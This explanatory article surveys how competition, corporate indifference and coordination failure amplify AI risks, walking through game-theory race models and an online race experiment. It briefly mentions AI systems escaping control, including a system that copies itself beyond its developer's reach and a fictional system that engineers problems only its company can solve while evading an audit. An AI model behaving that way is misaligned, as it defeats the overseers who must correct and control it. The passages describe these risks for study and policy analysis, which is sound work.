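# Risk amplifiers in AI development: competitive pressure, corporate indifference and coordination failure

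## What a risk amplifier is

A risk amplifier is a condition that makes several other harms from artificial intelligence more likely or more severe, without being a harm itself. The harms it amplifies, called base risks, include someone using an AI system to build a weapon, a system failing in a hospital or a power grid, and a developer losing control of a system that pursues the wrong goal. Competition between AI companies is the standard example of a risk amplifier. Racing to market does no harm in itself, but if it leads two companies to cut their safety checks from two months to two weeks, it raises every base risk that those checks might have caught.

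Three risk amplifiers are institutional. Competitive pressure is the loss a developer expects if it moves more slowly than its rivals. Corporate indifference means going ahead with a product that people in the company know has a serious problem. A coordination failure is an outcome that all parties would trade for a safer one, but that no party can escape by acting alone.

Roughly, a risk amplifier makes base risks worse but would not be dangerous without them. Fierce competition over spreadsheet software does not threaten human survival, whereas a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer has no competitors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological attack, these are a model with the relevant knowledge, the release of the pathogen, and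 the deaths. Competition is not one of these steps, but it can make each more likely to lead to the next, for instance by pushing a company to sell the model before anyone has checked it for dangerous knowledge.

### Where the term comes from

The term "risk amplifier" comes from a textbook by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). Its chapter *Risk Amplifiers*, which describes the situation as of 2024, lists seven: accidents, indifference, unpredictability, black boxes (even a model's developers understand little of its inner workings), the scale of deployment, race dynamics and coordination challenges. The later version of the chapter, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), keeps five of these: race dynamics, accidents, indifference, coordination challenges (now called collective action problems) and unpredictability.

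The idea of a risk amplifier is older than the term. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord wrote about existential risk factors, which the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines as factors that raise the probability of an existential catastrophe. This definition covers only the likelihood of the very worst outcomes. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, came closer to the idea with its "cross-cutting risk factors", which are features of the technology or of the society around it that can make many different risks worse at once.

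CeSIA's list combines different kinds of items. An accident is a harm, or at least the start of one, so by the strict definition it is a base risk. Unpredictability and black boxes are features of the technology that even a developer with no rivals and the best intentions would face. The scale of deployment measures how far a harm can spread. That leaves competition, indifference and failed coordination, which people could change by law or contract without learning anything new about neural networks. The evidence on these three also comes mostly from economics and company files, and much less from tests run on models. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recognise both technical and economic obstacles to managing risk, including unpredictable capabilities, poorly understood models and companies' economic incentives.

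The line between technology and institutions is not sharp. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a fictional company whose automated system learns to create problems that only the company's own tools can solve. Worried employees secure an outside audit, but the auditors find nothing because nobody can interpret the system and no rule requires it to be interpretable. The system's opacity, a technical property, allows corporate indifference to persist.

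### Other ways of sorting the same factors

Critch and Russell use a decision tree to sort society-wide harms by accountability. The tree's questions are whether one identifiable group created the technology, whether it expected a major effect on society, whether it expected a substantial risk, and whether it intended harm and, if so, was acting for a state. A company that foresaw the danger, did not want it and went ahead anyway falls under "willful indifference", one of six types of risk, alongside criminal and state weaponization. Critch and Russell do not use the term "amplifier", but they begin their discussion of willful indifference by remarking that unconcerned creators make all the previously listed harms more likely, which is what an amplifier does. Competition is not a separate category in the tree. It appears in a story in which companies that keep human managers lose out to automated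 ones until people can no longer stop the process.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, name four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, the AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Their list puts the AI race and organisational risks, which are conditions that shape how companies behave, alongside two kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of 272 experts, similarly lists "competitive dynamics" as a risk and defines it in terms of a higher chance that developers release unsafe systems.

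A decision tree has to put each harm in exactly one category, which is sensible for anyone who wants to know whom to hold responsible. But a reader who adds up the categories, counting the harm from unsafe systems and then counting competition as a further harm because it leads to unsafe systems, has counted the same damage twice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, allow expected losses to be summed only where there is no double-counting. They also observe that competitive pressure often acts less as an initiating event than through other mechanisms, such as evaluation or the timing of a release.

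### What amplification does to the numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that three independent base risks each have a 2% chance of happening in any given year. The chance of getting through the year with none of them is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%, so the chance of at least one is 5.9%. Adding a fourth risk of the same size raises this to 7.8%. If an amplifier instead doubles the probability of each of the original three, it rises to 11.5%.

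| Situation | At least one in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Three base risks at 2% | 5.9% | 45% |
| Four base risks at 2% | 7.8% | 55% |
| Three base risks, doubled to 4% | 11.5% | 71% |

A government facing the 11.5% total risk could reduce it to 7.8% by eliminating one of the three base risks, or to 5.9% by removing the amplifier. The amplifier matters more here because it doubles each base risk. If it raised each by only a tenth, it would lift the total from 5.9% to 6.5%, and the fourth base risk would be the bigger concern. Whether an amplifier deserves priority therefore depends on how much it raises each risk, which has to be measured.

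Base risks that share an amplifier are not independent. Suppose the amplifier is present in a random half of all years, and each base risk is 4% in those years and 2% in the others, for an average of 3%. Three independent risks of 3% would all strike in the same year 27 times in a million. With the shared amplifier, they would do so 36 times in a million, a third more often, because it raises all three risks in the same years. The chance of at least one harm barely changes, but several harms are more likely to strike together, when hospitals, regulators and emergency services are already stretched.

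A risk amplifier can make harms more severe as well as more likely. Suppose there are three risks, each with a 2% chance per year of causing a loss of 100 units. The expected loss is 6 units a year, and doubling the probabilities raises it to 12. If the amplifier also makes each loss 50% larger, the expected loss rises to 18. Faster and wider deployment is the obvious way for severity to increase. Critch and Russell point out that a chatbot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park produces a pleasant walk, while a million copies with the same fault that persuade a million people produce a terrible crowd. Grey and Segerie give a real case from financial trading, where the rewards for speed spread automated trading before markets had adequate circuit breakers (rules that halt trading when prices fall sharply), which contributed to flash crashes. Hendrycks and colleagues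 write that the 2010 crash wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes, though the market soon recovered.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the people outside it

The prisoner's dilemma, a model from game theory, shows how companies that all prefer to be careful can end up careless. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a new model fully or rush it out. Each cell gives the value of the outcome to A and then to B, again in invented units.

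| | B tests in full | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests in full** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by testing. Neither can gain by changing its own choice alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. When rivals reach this outcome gradually, each cutting safety work in response to the other's last cut, the process is called a race to the bottom. Grey and Segerie note that everyone ends up with less safety than they wanted and roughly the same position in the race as before.

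An enforceable fine of 2 units for rushing would solve the problem in this table, because testing would then have the higher payoff in both columns. Customers might have the same effect by leaving a company after a faulty release. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that competition need not reduce safety, because liability and the value of a reliable product can change the payoffs. Researchers build formal models of AI races largely to find out which payoffs are realistic.

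The table also leaves out everyone except A and B. An externality is the part of a harm that falls on others, so whoever causes it does not take it into account. The UK government paper gives the example of carbon emissions: the company that produces them bears only a small part of the damage, and so has too little reason to cut them. If each rushed model did 5 units of harm to the public, the numbers in the table would not change. A deal between A and B would therefore get them to the top left corner, but it would protect the public only as far as their own interests required. A monopolist, who has no rival to make a deal with, would still leave others to bear part of the harm.

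"Testing in full" has a fairly definite meaning for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. A safety framework is the company's published set of rules on which safeguards a model needs before the company may train it further or release it. The evaluation group METR compared several frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found thresholds for dangerous capabilities, commitments to test whether a model is approaching them, protection against theft of the model, and conditions for halting development. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the first frameworks appeared in late 2023, beginning with one from the developer Anthropic. A system card is the report a company publishes with a model on how it tested the model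 and what it found. The visible effects of a risk amplifier can include a shorter test, a looser threshold, or a thin or late system card.

### Telling the three apart

The Ford Pinto, a small American car with a fuel tank that could explode in rear-end collisions, shows why clear tests are useful, because two sources classify the case differently. Hendrycks and colleagues blame competition, citing imports' growing share of the market and Ford's plan to design and manufacture the car in only 25 months. Grey and Segerie blame indifference. They say Ford discovered the fault, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than recalls, and kept producing the car.

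Both can be right, because they answer different questions. One is whether the company would have acted differently without rivals, and the other is whether people in the company knew of the danger. As these two works describe the Pinto case, the answer to both is yes. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 involved knowledge without rivalry, though in a government agency rather than a company. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the space race had largely faded by then, yet the launch went ahead despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws. There could also be rivalry without knowledge, if a developer rushed out a model to beat competitors while sincerely believing it to be safe.

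A coordination failure occurs when all the parties would accept a binding deal but no deal exists. If one developer expects to win and prefers winning to safety, it would reject any deal, and the problem is a conflict of interest that more meetings will not resolve. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds in a model of competing labs that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, so racing while calling for common rules does not by itself prove that a company is indifferent.

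It is hard to establish whether competitive pressure, corporate indifference or coordination failure amplified a particular risk. Nobody can observe how a company would have behaved without rivals, and a company in trouble has every reason to blame them. Memos and emails can show that an engineer warned of a danger, but not necessarily that the board decided to accept it. A company's stated willingness to sign an agreement is weak evidence when there is no agreement to sign.

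### How they feed one another

The amplifiers also cause one another, which is another reason not to add them up as if they were separate. Competition makes companies more indifferent, because the more a company stands to lose by waiting, the harder it is for a worried employee to be heard. Critch and Russell doubt that a company already profiting from its strategy will change course without some chance of exposure or outside intervention. Indifference also intensifies competition, because a company that ignores a known fault ships earlier, and its rivals see the release date without knowing about the fault.

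Hendrycks and colleagues trace one such chain to a base risk. A race leads a company to save money on information security, someone leaks or steals one of its models, and a malicious person gets hold of it. Each step is an ordinary business decision or crime. In another scenario, researchers at a careless company mistake gains in general capability for gains in safety. Development then accelerates, competitive pressure grows, and there is less time to learn how to control the resulting systems.

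Racing also makes a race harder to end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it promotes secrecy and would make it much harder for the parties, presumably the United States and China, to cooperate on essential safety research. Secrecy also hinders a binding deal, because each side needs some way to check that the other is keeping it. The paper notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. In the table's terms, they use the fear of being the only one to test as an argument against a rule that would make everyone test.

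## Game-theory models of AI races

The prisoner's dilemma assumes from the outset that each of two companies does better by rushing. Researchers who build a formal model of a race instead derive the payoffs from assumptions about how much a precaution slows development, what the winner gains, and who suffers if the technology goes wrong. In some of these models developers abandon most of their precautions, while in others they hold back without any law or agreement requiring it.

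### A race in which every precaution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team receives a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams never finish their AIs, so their precautions don't affect the outcome.

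A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The range μ represents the importance of skill. If μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

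Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, consider a team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. It can expect s from winning and s(1 − e) from a rival's win, so each extra win is worth the difference, se. The gain is εse/μ.
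- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. The loss is ε/n.

Trimming stops paying when the two are equal, which gives s = μ/(en). If this comes out above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose s = 1/5, and the chance is 80%. If the two teams' enmity is halved (e = 0.5), they choose complete safety and the chance falls to zero. The number of teams and their enmity enter the formula only as a product, so halving either has the same effect. The zero does not deserve much weight, because the model assumes that a fully careful team cannot have an accident.

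### Knowing who is ahead

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', Armstrong and colleagues find that it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1). With two teams and e = 1, that is half of x. Even a team of the highest possible capability is then only as careful as every team was when none knew its own capability, and weaker teams are less careful. The most capable team still wins, and the chance of disaster becomes 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), which in this example is 1 − 2/6, or two thirds.

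If every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety to the capability gap between the top two teams, divided by e. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions to overtake. The table applies the formulas for all three cases, with μ = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
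|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams have no information about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, since its recklessness matters only if it wins, and stronger teams then take more risks to stay ahead. When enmity is low, full information is safer than partial information, because a leader that can see it is far ahead can be careful without losing the race.

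Adding teams raises the risk in all these examples, but it can lower it in other cases. When capability matters a great deal (μ = 6, with e = 0.5) and each team knows only its own, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

These results all depend on each team choosing its safety level only once. A team can use what it learns to choose that level, but it can never change it in response to what a rival does.

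### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a company's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, the industry devotes more of it to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to doom.

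They also find a critical market size, below which each company expects to gain from achieving AGI. With more companies, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but they race anyway. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of its authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

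The cutoff matters for policy because extra resources can have opposite effects on risk on either side of it. More resources per company always bring AGI closer, but when there are few companies, they can spend some of those resources on safety, and the risk of doom can fall. Restricting access to computing power could therefore make an industry with few companies less safe, even though it would help in a crowded one.

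The model would also explain why some executives call for common rules while investing billions in AI, though a company that wanted rules to keep out newcomers would do much the same.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case of racing at a loss. In a simple example, every company would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, which is equally likely whoever gets there first. A company deciding whether to go first or let a rival do so faces the same expected loss either way, so only the prize affects its choice. This would still be true if the loss were a million units. The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the resulting zone, where companies invest as fast as they can despite expecting to lose by it.

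The cancellation works only if a company's own choice doesn't change the danger. If speeding up adds to the danger, the company has some reason to slow down, and its choice depends on whether that reason outweighs the incentive to win the prize.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan tries to quantify AI races with a model of the "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future profits of all three. Otherwise, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

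Imagine offering the labs one more month of delay. They will accept if the month removes enough danger, which Gan measures as cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the period. (While the total is small, 1% of cumulative hazard is roughly a one-point chance of catastrophe.) How much is enough depends on who decides:

- **Under a common rule** all three labs wait together. Nobody gains or loses ground in the contest, so the only cost is that profits arrive a month later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the month has to remove 0.25% of hazard.
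- **A lab deciding alone, with no prize at stake,** makes all three labs safer by waiting but counts only its own safety, a third of the total. The requirement triples to 0.75%.
- **A lab deciding alone, with a prize at stake,** also gives up some of its odds of winning. This adds 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%.

The last figure is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which Gan sets at one half. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much arriving early helps. Gan sets it at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the industry would if it decided together.

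| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Capabilities still advance even with a research share of only 0.06%, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, which allows more than eleven doublings in 69 months. In the last row, a government willing to impose a one-year delay but not a four-year one would still face a 47% chance of catastrophe.

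In Gan's model, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap between 75% and 5.8% risk, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each lab must first count all the danger that its own research creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The contest's share depends so much on the order because the two causes multiply each other's effects.

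Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule now lowers the risk to 3.8%, so racing is still far more dangerous, but the contest's average share of the gap drops to 44%. At this lower level of danger, the hazard externality therefore accounts for slightly more of the gap than the contest for the prize does.

### What Gan assumed

The important inputs are judgements and assumptions, not observations of AI companies. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the 40% chance under strict regulation are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 40% figure determines how much safety research achieves in the model. Gan assumes that labs spend 5% of their compute on safety and that the danger ends when the takeoff does.

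Gan set the model's contest sensitivity by assuming that labs spend 50% of their compute on capability research and solving for the value that would make them choose that share. If labs do spend this much and the model's other numbers are right, impatience and shared danger are too weak to explain it. But the model cannot show that the prize is the cause, because the contest sensitivity was chosen to produce this level of spending.

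No contest sensitivity produces the 50% share if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. In the second case, labs would exceed 50% even with no prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10%, which are below that limit. The researchers were not asked about a full-speed takeoff, for which the figure should be higher, but their answers suggest that the decomposition depends on a fairly pessimistic view of the danger.

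The risk also depends on the number of labs. Two labs put 11% of their compute into research and the risk is 53%, while four or five put in as much as they can and the risk is 81%. These figures assume that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

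### One cautious lab, and audits without a speed limit

If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same restriction would achieve if it bound all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single company's restraint. They find that rivals should slow down too if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value, and by speeding up if it is small. At Gan's own settings, they do not respond to a small cut at all.

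Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies accepted safety controls and outside audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the labs race as fast with the accord as without it. This follows almost directly from the model's set-up, since the labs race for the reward for arriving early and the accord doesn't change that reward.

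If audits pushed every lab to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, taking the extra compute from customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel 26% to 34% of the benefit.

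A drop of 21 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe would still be a remarkably large effect for an audit. Gan also does not model how well the accord's monitoring works. Gan's negative result does not cover audits in which the auditor can hold back a dangerous model, because that would in effect limit speed.

### When companies hold back on their own

The labs in Gan's model pick a research share at the start and keep it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. This allows pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development so that safety work can keep up.

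Each of the two companies develops at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's readiness, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing company. Both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only when the more advanced company is above the threshold. A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

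In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. Suppose the companies are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at α − β but they face the hazard. If both keep pace with safety, they avoid the hazard but their profits grow at only g(α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth and λ to the hazard. When λ is smaller than the added growth, both prefer to race, and no pacing arrangement can last.

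Now take a company that is ahead of a rival who will race no matter what. By slowing to the speed of the safety threshold, it gives up (1 − g)α of growth and avoids the hazard for as long as it keeps its lead. If λ is greater than (1 − g)α, slowing down pays even against this rival, and all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. With values that Fudenberg and Koh use in one example (α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2), the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1:

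| Hazard | Equilibria | What the companies want |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting pacing | Both would rather race |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Both would rather pace, but each races if it expects the other to |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not all-out racing | A leader slows down even if its rival does not |

Only the middle row contains a coordination failure between the companies. In the top row, they would refuse a deal to slow down, even though the public may be far worse off without one. Fudenberg and Koh leave out the public's losses.

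The model is also least predictive in the middle row, because both outcomes are equilibria and the mathematics gives no way to choose between them. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits for a rival who never stops racing earns about 1.5% less than a leader that races from the start. Such a small difference can keep a race going even though both companies would prefer to end it.

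In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, companies are more patient, or the hazard is higher. The effect of hazard contradicts the "suicide region" result, in which the size of the catastrophe deters nobody. In their model, the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, because it controls how far AI gets ahead of safety. But if safety is already far behind at the start, the leader keeps racing even under the strategy that would otherwise produce pacing.

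### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough months late. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their game-theory model and assume that profits and danger also arise only when a company deploys its AI model. A company that secretly starts to race can then build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

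With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3 in their formulas, and the other values as before, pacing together is worth 0.400 to each company. A company that breaks away gets 0.345 if its rival notices at once and starts racing too, so it has no reason to cheat. If the rival never notices, it gets 0.417. Breaking away becomes the better choice, and pacing collapses, if the rival takes longer than about 0.6 of the model's (arbitrary) time units to notice.

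Openness affects whether pacing holds only when the hazard is intermediate. When the hazard is low, pacing fails however open the companies are, and when it is high enough, pacing holds despite any delay. For intermediate hazards, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress.

Armstrong and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, since in their model teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. The two results concern different kinds of knowledge. In the one-shot race, a team learns how strong its rivals are and can only use this to decide how much risk to take. In the continuing race, a company learns what its rival is doing and can respond, which restrains the rival. Real disclosures tend to reveal both. A report to an evaluator that a company is not speeding up would help with pacing, whereas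 a published test score showing that two companies are nearly tied could make each of them more reckless.

Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research speeds up all of them equally, so they slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan concedes that real open-source releases are different because they come late, leave out part of the labs' research, and are also available to foreign rivals.

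### Laggards and safer technology

Most of these models assume identical competitors. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead studies a leading state and a laggard, each deciding whether to deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two are moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is close behind, it deploys the technology before it is safe for a chance at an advantage.

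The effect of holding a rival back therefore depends on how hostile the rivals are. Between bitter enemies, the shared risk falls when a capable laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. When the rivalry is milder, however, catching up leads the laggard to use a technology it would otherwise not have used.

The same work finds that when competitors are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer encourages their use. This effect, which economists call risk compensation, can cancel some or all of the benefit or even raise the overall risk. The labs in Gan's model respond similarly when safety research becomes more productive, but this offsets at most about a third of the gain. Whether risk compensation merely reduces the value of safety research or makes it harmful depends on the size of the effect, which the models do not settle.

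### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make companies slower. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can release a product now or test it for a period first. Releasing the product reveals whether it is safe. The company that releases first keeps more than half the market later on. If its product proves unsafe, it withdraws the product and pays for part of the harm.

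An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a race to the bottom. The product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 1 unit per period across the whole market, and an unsafe one costs 4.5 units in liability. The two products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. Testing is perfectly reliable. A company that releases first keeps 75% of the market in the second period. Each cell gives the value to A and then to B.

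| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.50 |
| **A releases now** | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.35 |

If both companies test, each has an 80% chance of earning half the market, worth 0.40. Releasing without testing has an expected first-period value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5, or −0.1. A company that does this alone bears the whole loss but then has an 80% chance of keeping three quarters of the market, for a total of 0.50. If both release without testing, they split the loss and the market and get 0.35 each. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but the payoffs now follow from stated facts about the market.

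The outcome depends on the market share kept by the first company to release, and that share can be changed. If it is only 52%, both companies test. At 60%, each company tests if it expects the other to test and releases if it expects the other to release, so there are two equilibria. When both release in such a case, Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

Unreliable testing can make companies wait too long to release a product instead of rushing it out. When the products are similar and tests miss most faults, the best way to find out whether a product is safe is to watch a rival release one. Each company would therefore like the other to go first, and fewer of them release early than would maximise their joint profit. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the companies move from racing to the bottom, to waiting for each other, and then to a stage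 where neither would release early even if they could coordinate.

Choi and colleagues assume that withdrawing an unsafe product stops the harm. This is reasonable for a medical chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that has copied itself outside its developer's control. So their finding about waiting is best applied only to the more ordinary base risks.

### Comparing the assumptions

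| Model | Who bears a disaster | Does safety cost speed? | Can rivals respond to each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | All teams equally | Yes, one for one | No, each team chooses once |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | All companies, whoever causes it | Yes, both use the same budget | No, each company chooses once |
| Gan | All labs lose their future profits | Speed itself adds danger; safety spending is fixed | No, each lab keeps to one research share |
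| Fudenberg and Koh | Both companies lose their future profits | Only when a company has to wait for the safety threshold | Yes, at once or after a delay |
| Choi and colleagues | The company at fault pays part, society the rest | Yes, testing takes a period | Partly: companies see a rival's release, but not its tests |

The last column explains much of the disagreement. If each company chooses only once, no company can reward a rival for restraint or punish it for racing, so a race is hard to avoid unless the rewards change. If companies can observe and respond to each other, the threat of a future race can keep them from starting one now. Real companies do respond to each other, so the single-choice models probably overstate how hard a race is to avoid. Those models are more realistic when gaining a lead is decisive, because any response then comes too late.

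In all these models, companies' choices depend on how large they believe the hazard is, and nobody has measured those beliefs. A company whose executives think disaster very unlikely belongs in the top row of Fudenberg and Koh's table of hazards, and one whose executives are frightened may belong in the bottom row. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies agree on where the safety threshold lies and how fast the hazard rises above it. Real developers disagree about both, and the table doesn't cover the game between a cautious company and a rival that sees no danger.

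Watching companies race does not show which model is right. They may race because they think the danger is small, because they expect their rivals to race regardless, or because most of the harm would fall on other people. All three reasons lead to the same hurried releases, but the first calls for better evidence about the danger, the second for an agreement that companies can verify, and the third for liability for the harm.

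The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker with one set of aims. They leave out what happens between employees, such as a manager failing to pass on an engineer's warning, so they cannot represent corporate indifference. Detecting it requires evidence from inside companies.

The models predict the direction of effects, such as less care when rivals are close and less restraint when progress is hidden. Researchers cannot experiment on the AI industry itself, but they can test these predictions by putting people in a simplified race, varying the prize or what the players can see, and checking whether the players behave as predicted.

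## Experiments and war games

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to run a company racing the other's for "technological supremacy". Their results suggest that people copy a rival's risky moves. Because every participant had a rival, the results do not show whether having one makes people take more risks.

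### How the race worked

In each round, the two players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw what the other had chosen. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round. Players got 2 units each if both chose Unsafe and 1 each if both chose Safe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending. Whoever was ahead then won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

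At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in it. The loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who won after choosing Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of a setback.

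The table gives a player's expected earnings in a race of average length (nine rounds) if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum chance of a setback is 60% or 90%, two players who stay Safe do much better than two who race, and neither would gain by racing from start to finish. But a single Unsafe move puts a player half a step ahead of a rival who stays Safe, which is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, even when the maximum is 90%, and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. Even a careful player therefore has a reason to make an Unsafe move, and the rival then has a reason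 to respond.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main regressions, which relate each choice to what had happened before it, cover 338 people and 2,888 decisions. Participants were 28.5 years old on average, and 44% were South African.

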